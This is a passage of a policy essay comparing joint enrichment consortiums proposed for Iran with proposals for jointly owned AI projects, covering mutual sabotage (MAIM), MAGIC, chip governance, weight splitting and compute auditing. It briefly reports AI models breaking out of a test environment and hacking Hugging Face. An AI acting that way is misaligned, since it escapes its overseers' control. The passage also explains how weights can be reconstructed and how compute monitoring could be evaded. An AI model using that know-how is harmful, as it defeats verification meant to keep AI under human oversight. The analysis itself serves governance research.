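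Evacuation could also leave a jointly run plant under Iranian control. In Thomson and Forden's plan, foreigners would make up most of every shift, so Iran would have to expel them to take over. A war scare could drive them out without Iran breaking any promise. Iranian operators kept the Bushehr reactor running with a few Russian volunteers, and they might do the same with centrifuges. A consortium agreement should therefore require the operators to stop feeding uranium into the machines whenever foreign staffing falls below a fixed level. Inspectors or remote instruments would have to confirm that the feed had stopped. Iran might object that any threat of war could then close its plant.

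Some volunteers would probably stay in a joint plant too, but how well they protected it would depend on how their government would respond if they were killed. After the strikes of March and April 2026, Russia protested, warned of catastrophe and arranged safe passage for its buses, but the reports do not mention a threat to retaliate. An attacker would probably be most careful with its own citizens or those of a close ally, so a few Americans at Natanz might have deterred the United States more than several hundred Russians. Iran invited American partners in 2005 and reportedly again in 2025, but Washington could also have ordered any American staff home.

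Foreign engineers can leave a plant under threat, but shareholders cannot take their investment with them. Barakah is the closest test of whether foreign ownership deters attack, because the South Korean power company Kepco built the plant and bought an 18% stake in the companies behind it. The stake evidently did not stop whoever sent the drone. One attack is thin evidence, and a government that traded heavily with South Korea might have been more reluctant to damage Kepco's investment. Still, money is easier to replace than people, and an attacker that feared an Iranian bomb could offer to compensate the shareholders for a ruined plant.

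### Advancing behind foreign partners

If foreign partners did deter attacks, Iran might use the protection to move closer to a bomb. In 1981, the Israeli government said that the danger of releasing radiation would have kept it from bombing a working Iraqi reactor, forcing it to watch passively while Iraq produced atomic weapons. Foreign engineers at Natanz could put Israel in the same position, because bombs that destroyed forbidden cascades would also kill people working on permitted ones.

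The usual answer is that the same engineers would notice the forbidden work and report it. This is convincing for an abrupt change, such as enriching to 90%, after which most partners would leave. It is less convincing for gradual steps. Iran might ask for a few more cascades, then for uranium enriched to 20% for a research reactor, and each request might seem too minor to justify abandoning an expensive plant. Israel, which no proposal gave a vote, could watch the breakout time shrink while the foreigners' presence made an attack harder to justify.

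Bushehr offers little evidence on this danger, since Russia controls the fuel and the plant has no centrifuges. Osirak offers slightly more, because French technicians were there for years while Saddam was at least interested in a bomb. But neither Reiter nor Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq made much progress towards one there. Iraq's large weapons effort came later, at secret sites with no foreign partner.

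An agreement could limit the risk by requiring partners to withdraw their staff within days if the IAEA reported enrichment above the agreed level or unapproved centrifuges. If Iran cheated, it would lose the protection that the foreign staff's presence provides. The rule would have to define a breach in numbers so that the owners could not argue indefinitely over small increases.

Such a rule would also make any departure of foreign staff alarming. Foreign companies leave for many reasons, and Rosatom began moving children out of Bushehr before the 2026 war started. Iran might mistake an ordinary evacuation for a sign of a coming air raid and rush to hide its uranium, which Israel might then mistake for a breakout. Iran would also have a motive to stop foreign staff from leaving, which would make them the hostages that Nephew and Clawson feared.

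## Threats against AI projects and proposals to own them jointly

Some writers on AI expect governments to consider attacking a rival's project to build the most capable AI systems, for much the same reason Israel attacked Iran's centrifuges. Others have proposed that several states own such a project jointly. Few in either group seem to have asked whether joint ownership would make an attack less likely.

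### Why a lead in AI could provoke an attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether countries might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things at least as well as people can. RAND, an American research organisation, published a version of the study, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 430*. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect it to arrive quickly and think the first country to build it will keep its lead. Leaders would also consider how well an attack would work, what they might lose by attacking and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time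 to catch up and less reason to fight. The conditions that make an attack most likely closely match Powell's large, rapid shift in power.

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appeared earlier, doubts that the shift would be so large. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable first strike nor a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, China would have less to fear from American AGI than Israel thought it had to fear from an Iranian bomb. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about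 to fail might still attack.

### The case for mutual sabotage

The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and a colleague restated and defended it in Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It runs roughly as follows:

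1. A state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them. It might even undermine nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully.
3. A small lead could soon become decisive if AI systems took over AI research completely and designed their own successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion.
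4. The developer might lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.
5. Rivals can interfere. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.
6. Threatened governments will therefore prepare to sabotage the project, starting with covert disruption and, as a last resort, bombing data centres.

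If every government expects rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none should risk one. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, even if the rival has attacked no one.

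Hendrycks and Khoja believe that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine. To make this less dangerous, they want governments to discuss which activities would provoke a response, begin with mild measures and allow some inspection. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as an escalation. Iran's experience somewhat supports this advice, since burying Fordow under a mountain made others more suspicious and did not stop the United States from bombing it.

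### Would the threat work?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, agrees that governments will not ignore a rival's progress towards it. Its main criticism, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), is of the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that the process might then move too fast to stop. A government could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training, so a foreign intelligence service would have even more trouble judging its abilities.

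Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. But it is much harder to tell when AI research has become fully automated than when a power grid has gone down. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit.

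Inspections would help, but MIRI notes that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make governments accept inspectors, and without inspectors a government may not know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten broader targets until its rival opened its laboratories, but this would increase the risk of war. MIRI would prefer an earlier red line, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would be easier to monitor, for much the same reason that zero enrichment would be easier to monitor than a cap, but it would also delay more of the benefits of AI.

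Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, well below Dalnoki-Veress's figure. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them, although MIRI cautions that it has seen only a few. In the earlier decision rule, s, the chance that the rival succeeds after an attack, might be almost as high as q, the chance without one.

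Three RAND researchers, including Michael Mazarr, doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja quote another RAND objection, that a government loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. They answer that a government that raced ahead would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that early sabotage would show how seriously others took the matter.

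Mazarr's strongest objection is that two powers watching for each other to cross an ambiguous threshold would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger. They are probably right that governments would be nervous without the doctrine, but a public threat to attack would still give each side a reason to plan for the other's attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

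Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over restricting the pace of AI progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and over a long period, with no single moment when one country could seize permanent control. If AI research accelerated itself as sharply as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep.

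### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The war between Iran, Israel and the United States brought the first physical attacks on large commercial data centres. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Iran had attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Egypt Independent, Iran and the United States attacked at least five data centres in the region. In April a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

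None of these attacks was clearly meant to stop a rival from developing more powerful AI. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran was signalling how damaging a direct conflict with it would be by hitting civilian infrastructure (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026). The attacks are better evidence that data centres are exposed to missiles and drones than that governments will start wars over AI.

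They are also evidence against the idea that foreign ownership protects a site. The Revolutionary Guards named eighteen American companies as legitimate targets, so American ownership seems to have attracted attacks on buildings in Arab countries. A jointly owned AI project might have the same problem, because an enemy of any one owner could attack it to hurt that owner, even in a war unrelated to AI.

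### A single world project: MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most ambitious plan for joint ownership. Member states would jointly support one institution to develop advanced AI, and would share its benefits equitably. They would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development worldwide but permit systems built for narrow purposes. *Taking control* (2023) describes the consortium's facilities as closed to outsiders, with an isolated computer network and security clearances for staff. A worldwide cap on the computing power used for AI would let the consortium work without racing anyone.

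Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the consortium to reduce the danger that AI would escape human control. They did not present it as a way to prevent attacks, but if the United States and China both joined and obeyed the moratorium, neither would have a rival project to sabotage. The paper does not address whether states would agree to a moratorium or what rules they would need to enforce one.

Enforcement could bring back the threat of bombing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In 2008, Luers, Pickering and Walsh had similarly kept military action as the final penalty if Iran seized a jointly run enrichment plant. Under both proposals, countries would be responding to a clearer violation rather than a disputed suspicion. But the enrichment plan applied only to Iran, while MAGIC's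 members would have to threaten anyone who built a forbidden project, possibly including a nuclear power.

### An American-led project modelled on Intelsat

Earlier writers on an international AGI project often modelled it on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, instead suggests Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global satellite communications network. The paper argues that people would use AGI mainly for business, as they did the satellites, rather than for war or science.

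The philosopher William MacAskill develops the idea of joint ownership in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democracies would found and own the project, with votes in proportion to their shares, and would ban training frontier AI outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and run the project from day to day. According to Forethought, the other members would have real influence over only a few important decisions. No single country would control all the computers and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

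MacAskill thinks these terms would make the plan easier for Washington to accept and prevent bureaucratic delays. The other members would have reason to examine them carefully, because France held nearly the same majority in Eurodif, where Iran had little say. If the United States respected the arrangement in a crisis, MacAskill's plan would protect minority owners better than Eurodif did, because it reserves some decisions for joint control and divides control of the machines and weights.

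Of the three main proposals, this one comes closest to addressing the risk of attack. MacAskill wants the project to give countries outside it a reason to cooperate instead of spying, racing or engaging in brinkmanship. Sharing the benefits might reassure a country that mainly feared poverty or exclusion from the technology. It would do much less to reassure China if China feared American domination, because the plan would combine the democracies' resources under American leadership and forbid China to compete. By the reasoning of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the plan looks very much like the bid for dominance that provokes sabotage. Like Israel under the enrichment plans, China would be judging a project in which it had no vote.

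A related proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), combines an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies with treaties and inspections modelled on nuclear ones. It relies on frontier AI still needing huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, which inspectors could watch.

### A partnership of middle powers

Two more recent proposals leave out the United States and China but don't try to stop them from developing advanced AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) address mid-sized economies that have skilled researchers and some computing power but cannot keep up alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028,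 up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

The members would share these costs. They could contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive access to the models in return, perhaps in proportion to their contributions, as at CERN. The project would have fewer main sites than members, so that researchers could work together. Some of the computing could take place elsewhere. Appointed managers would make most decisions without waiting for every government to agree. Other AI projects, inside or outside the member states, could continue.

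Abecassis and colleagues appeal to sovereignty, because a country that depends on foreign AI might lose access to it, and a country that refuses to depend on it might fall behind. Their argument resembles Iran's argument for making its own nuclear fuel, and events in 2026 gave it some support. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave European organisations access to its Claude Mythos 5 model on 2 June so that they could find weaknesses in their software. Ten days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, for a reason that proved overstated. The government lifted the order on 1 July.

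Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue for joint ownership on safety grounds. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Owners would have a say in how developers train and test such models, which customers do not have. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that joint ownership does not by itself make a developer careful. They also note that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing capacity, and a partnership could pool Europe's capacity but not add to it.

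Neither proposal claims to make an attack less likely. The United States and China would probably have little reason to sabotage a partnership that remained behind them, but if it caught up, both would have another competitor to worry about. The partnership would make its members less dependent on the two leading countries, but those countries would fear each other as much as before.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat model | Middle-power partnership |
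|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | The states that sign up | Founding democracies, with 52% of votes for the United States | Mid-sized economies |
| Sites and control | Closed, isolated facilities | American management, with divided control of computers and weights | A few main sites in member states |
| Outside projects | Banned worldwide | Frontier training banned | Allowed |
| Main purpose | Keeping AI under human control | A temporary monopoly that no one country can abuse | Secure access and influence |
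| Claim about attacks | None directly | Less spying, racing and brinkmanship | None |

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive through transparency or shared technology. Joint ownership would be an example of the third. It could work between the United States and China only if each received something it valued and could check that the other was not building a better system elsewhere. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that such checks would expose military and commercial secrets, because armies and companies use the same AI. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Its members would share standards but keep their own projects.

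### How writers on AI have used Iran

Comparisons between AI and uranium are common. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares data centres with enrichment plants, since both need large investments and can serve safe or harmful purposes. Comparisons with Iran are rarer, and most concern the attacks on it. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing three months after the strikes of June 2025, call MAIM analogous to America's continuing efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, to explain that MAIM's threat comes before the weapon exists. They do not discuss what happened after the bombing to inspections or to Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, though both bear on whether pre-emption works.

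Other writers drew lessons about who should lead in AI. *Strike on Iran shows why US doesn't want to lose* (Pethokoukis, 2025), published two days after American bombers struck Fordow, cited Israel's and America's technical superiority as a reason to stay ahead of China. The newsletter Nonzero cited the same strikes as a reason to worry about America winning the AI race. In 2026 Kutuzov, a business journalist, connected the bombing of data centres with MAIM, a proposal that had treated such strikes as unlikely.

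Proposals for jointly owned AI seem to have made almost no use of the enrichment consortiums. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey wrote for scholars of nuclear disarmament but did not mention shared enrichment. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, Airbus, Intelsat, the ITER fusion project and the Human Genome Project as precedents. These projects are useful on costs and management, but none of them had to reassure a government that was considering bombing it. The plans for Iran did, so they are a better guide to that problem even though nobody carried them out.

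## How an AI consortium would differ from an enrichment consortium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares data centres with enrichment plants and AI chips with centrifuges. In both industries a scarce input passes through a large, costly plant, and governments can try to control that input. The comparison works well for the buildings and machines but much less well for the product, because a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

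### Whose soil and whose chips

Members of a jointly owned AI project would have to agree on where to build its data centres. Iran and its proposed partners never agreed on where to put the centrifuges. The host country's soldiers would control the site, and its grid operator could cut the power. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, found that 12% had serious delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country and shortages of money, power, skilled staff or chips.

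The host would still have less control than Iran had at Natanz, because an AI project also depends on its chip suppliers. Every AI project in the review whose chips were known used American designs. The US government could therefore hold back an AI facility in Oman or France by blocking sales of the next generation of chips to it. Iran made its own centrifuges, so the Princeton group could propose shipping Iranian machines to Oman. A small country hosting an AI consortium would be more like Switzerland in the 2007 Gulf proposal, providing a neutral site for machines supplied by others.

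Neutrality might not last. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) reports that Reuters saw a draft American letter telling dozens of countries they would be excluded from a US-led AI coalition if they also joined China's AI framework. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper hostile to the policy, but its account of the letter comes from Reuters.

An AI consortium could settle some of the dispute over location more easily. Members would receive a model's answers by cable, so they would not depend on shipments crossing a border. They could also divide the computers among several countries so that no host held a complete project, though this would probably slow the work. Urenco has a plant in each founding country, but each plant can enrich uranium by itself.

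A data centre is also harder to protect from attack than a centrifuge hall. According to the expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), nobody can currently defend data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make it very difficult to add chips later. Iran could put Fordow under a mountain because centrifuges need little space and power. A rival that knows it can still hit a data centre next year has less reason to attack it now, unless it fears that the contents will have been moved by then.

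### After a takeover

A government that seized an enrichment plant would still have to enrich the uranium. Even if it started with reactor fuel and the plant was big enough to fuel the Bushehr reactor, that would take about five days, plus the time to rearrange the cascades. A finished AI model requires no such step. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that someone who steals a model's weights can use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

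An AI model can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would be a one-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 13 minutes. An employee could also carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive, whereas the reactor fuel needed for one bomb weighs almost 800 kg.

The theft might also go unnoticed. Nuclear inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with what leaves it, and missing material is a warning. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Foreign staff in an AI consortium would have to watch network traffic, storage drives and the people allowed to use them. The copying would take minutes, whereas a shift manager at Natanz would have had days or weeks to notice new piping.

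Bombs could destroy a seized centrifuge hall before it had made enough uranium for a weapon, but they would achieve almost nothing once a stolen AI model had been copied to several countries. An attacker that expected a takeover would therefore want to strike before the model was finished, much as Israel wanted to bomb Osirak before the reactor started up.

A stolen AI model has limits that weapon-grade uranium does not. It needs chips to run, and a country with few chips could serve some users but could not run thousands of copies to do research. The model also goes out of date, while the uranium will be as useful in twenty years as it is today.

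Copying a model's weights could help honest partners. Iran lost access to Eurodif's uranium because France held all of it. If every member of an AI consortium kept a copy of the weights, none could cut another off from the existing model. But each copy would be another place to steal the weights from, so the members would have to weigh guaranteed access against the risk of theft.

### Secured chips

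Sealing a centrifuge protects its design. Copying the design is a smaller worry for AI chips, because very few factories could make them. Partners would instead want to control how the host uses the chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. This processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the data or the model. Its owners could also program it to block work that broke the rules.

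*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) compares this with two other designs. One would scatter about 10,000 tiny security blocks across less than 1% of a chip's area. Each would hold an allowance that shrank with use, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. The blocks would back one another up, but someone who opened the chip could get at all of them. The other design would adapt the counters already in chips such as Nvidia's H100. It would be the cheapest, but engineers built those counters to find faults, and a hostile owner could probably tamper with them.

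A chip that needed new licences to keep working would protect a shared plant better than a sealed centrifuge, which keeps spinning for whoever controls the building. It would be closer to the self-disabling centrifuge that Thomson and Forden wanted, and it could stop working without destroying itself. But whoever issued the licences could shut down the project, so a host would have the same reason to distrust the chip as Iran had to distrust a foreign-controlled switch.

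None of the stronger designs was ready in 2026. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms and found that those an international treaty would need most were the least mature. On-chip metering had no working prototype. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of simpler measures. It rates tamper-evident chips, which show that someone has interfered with them, as highly feasible within one to five years.

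Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard, since nuclear inspectors also rely on seals that reveal interference rather than prevent it. This argument is convincing for secret cheating, but tamper evidence does little against an open takeover, in which the host has already expelled its partners and no longer cares whether they find a broken seal.

Checking a chip's location is the verification method closest to use. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to include a way to show whether smugglers had diverted them. The US chip industry's association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia had privately told a sponsor of the bill that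 it could comply. The sponsor had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the bill would also accept periodic on-site audits. An owner who knew when auditors were coming could move the chips first, so the paper recommends random or very short-notice visits. Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip was, and a consortium would also need to know what the chip was computing.

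Rival governments would have to trust the security hardware itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several ways to build that trust, including checking existing designs, developing a new one together and using redundant designs. It also notes that governments would have to deal with the AI chips already in use, which lack this protection. Those chips are the closest counterpart to the centrifuges that Iran could have kept in a warehouse.

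### Locked weights

Another way to prevent a takeover is to ensure that no member ever holds the whole model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes three methods. Members could each store a different part of the weights, compute jointly without revealing their parts to one another, or encrypt the model so that it produces results only with the right keys. The paper found little earlier work on splitting models for shared control.

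Splitting a model does not fully secure it, because the parts have to work together. *SLIP* (2024) shows how a partner could reconstruct a missing part by observing its inputs and outputs. One layer of a model turns a list of numbers a into a new list σ(W·a), where W is the layer's table of weights and σ is a simple fixed function. If the partner sees both lists and can reverse σ, each query gives it a set of linear equations for W. When the input list has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 independent queries are enough to solve for every weight in the layer. *SLIP* offers a protocol that provably prevents this theft while the untrusted partner still does part of the computing.

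*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends the idea to training. Each participant handles only part of the model, and the system keeps changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so parts collected at different times do not fit together. The design depends on the whole project needing far more computing power than any participant or group of attackers has. That is a reasonable assumption for a network of small companies, but it would fail in a consortium where one country supplied most of the chips, as the United States might in MacAskill's plan, because that country would have enough computing power to rebuild the parts it was missing.

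Methods for dividing an AI model among consortium members are still research proposals, whereas sealed centrifuges have run commercially for years. But a divided model, unlike a seized centrifuge, would stop working if the other members withheld their parts. If the methods prove fast and secure enough, they would give AI partners an enforceable veto over the model's use, which Iran's partners could never have had over centrifuges.

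### Guaranteed access instead of guaranteed fuel

Several governments offered Iran a fuel guarantee if it gave up enrichment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a similar bargain for AI, modelled on the NPT: countries that accepted limits and inspection would receive access to the technology. It warns that AI may develop too fast for diplomacy and that companies might gain too much influence over the institution in charge.

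A promise of access to an AI model gives a customer less security than a promise of reactor fuel. A newly refuelled reactor can run for about a year after its supplier breaks off relations, and Iran could have stored several years of fuel assemblies. A customer who uses a model over the internet loses it as soon as the provider blocks the account, as European users of Claude Mythos 5 did in June 2026.

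A supplier also learns little about a buyer by selling it fuel, whereas a company that runs an AI model can often see what its customers ask and could quietly give them a worse version. A government might accept these risks for translating documents but not for planning its defence.

A copy of the weights inside the partner's country would serve as a fuel reserve that never ran out. But finished reactor fuel is difficult to turn into bomb material, while the weights are themselves what others fear. Encrypted weights on secured chips might be a compromise. The chips could carry a licence lasting a year or two, which would give the partner time to find another supplier after a cut-off, but would also let a government that had seized the chips use the weights for that long.

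Partners would also need a promise of access to future models. A reactor can run on the same kind of fuel for decades, but a country guaranteed only the best model of 2026 would soon fall behind. It would have to trust the consortium to keep that promise, even if the other owners considered some of the new models too dangerous to share.

AI customers have more alternatives than Iran had. They can turn to another developer or use a model whose weights are public, whereas the six powers negotiating with Iran included most of the world's large suppliers of enriched uranium. A country with a good substitute might accept a modest guarantee for ordinary commercial use. For military or intelligence work, I expect few governments would trust a guarantee that another state could withdraw overnight.

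### The covert path gets shorter

Physics fixes the separative work needed for a bomb, so better centrifuges reduce the number of machines needed but not the amount of work. In AI, chips improve, and the computation needed to reach a given ability also falls as researchers find better training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then compared ability with the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. If a training run takes 10²⁶ operations today, the same ability two years later takes

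10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 3% as much. To see what this means for a hidden project, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100, and that the run lasts 100 days. The original run would need about 29,000 chips, and the later one about 800.

The estimate is very uncertain, as the table shows for the same run after two years:

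| Yearly fall in computation | Basis in Ho and colleagues | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of the range | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 9-fold | Central estimate for the models with the best algorithms | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 50-fold | High end of the range | 4 × 10²² | 12 |

Much of the range comes from having only three families of models, all made by Meta, to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a slower rate in older data. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

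A small hidden project might also miss some of the gains, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). This matters most for the bottom row of the table. The project would also need computers for experiments, unless it already knew the best methods from employees who had worked in the consortium, as A.Q. Khan had worked for a Urenco subcontractor.

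Recent evidence suggests that the fall in training compute is real and that outsiders find it hard to see. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for shared limits on AI development. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

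The news alarmed some supporters of international limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it very bad for agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more computation, and that the danger depends on how much the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov is right that a hidden project of 800 chips matters only if a model trained on that many chips is dangerous.

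How much a secret AI project would matter depends on what governments fear. If they fear what a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon, small hidden projects will eventually be able to build such a model as costs fall, and a consortium could only delay this. If they fear a rival's lead, a secret project that reproduces a two-year-old model is much less worrying, because the consortium will have better models by then. By contrast, a first bomb would have changed Iran's position even if the design was old.

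Inspectors could search for undeclared data centres with infrared images, which Ansari says can reveal them by their heat. But a building with 800 chips would use about one megawatt, so inspectors could easily miss its heat among that of ordinary factories. Ansari also says software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has shown that the software works against operators who disguise what they are doing.

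Hidden work could also take place inside a declared data centre. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record how they use all their chips and let auditors check the records, much as nuclear plants account for uranium. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. On the assumptions above, 6% of a year's work by 100,000 chips is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three-quarters of what today's 10²⁶ run needs, and two years later it would be enough for 27 runs that match today's.

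### No civilian grade

Reactor fuel is enriched to far below weapons grade, so inspectors can check a plant by measuring its enrichment level. A plant that makes reactor fuel has no reason to run a cascade that enriches uranium to 60%.

AI has no equivalent of an enrichment grade. The same model can help a company write software and help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's network. Governments have used training computation as a substitute, but they disagree about where to set the limit. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a limit of 10²⁶ operations had left the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now supports a limit of 10²⁵. Sacks objected that this would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones.

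Any fixed limit on computation would also become outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Lowering the limit to match would restrict more and more harmless projects. Enrichment limits don't have this problem, because 5% enriched uranium will be as far from bomb material in 2050 as it is now.

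Another possible measure is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems. This also seems to be a poor guide to ability. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical results on this measure but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the research AI is doing, and have independent evaluators check the results.

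A consortium might do better to regulate how companies use computing than to regulate the models themselves. Dean and Larsen distinguish computing used to make models more capable from computing used to serve customers. In their example, a company uses 66% of its computing to improve models without an agreement and 20% with one. This distinction would give a consortium something like a civilian purpose that auditors could check. But the owners could move chips from serving customers to research within hours, much faster than Iran could have rearranged its cascades.

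### Rivals instead of one weaker state

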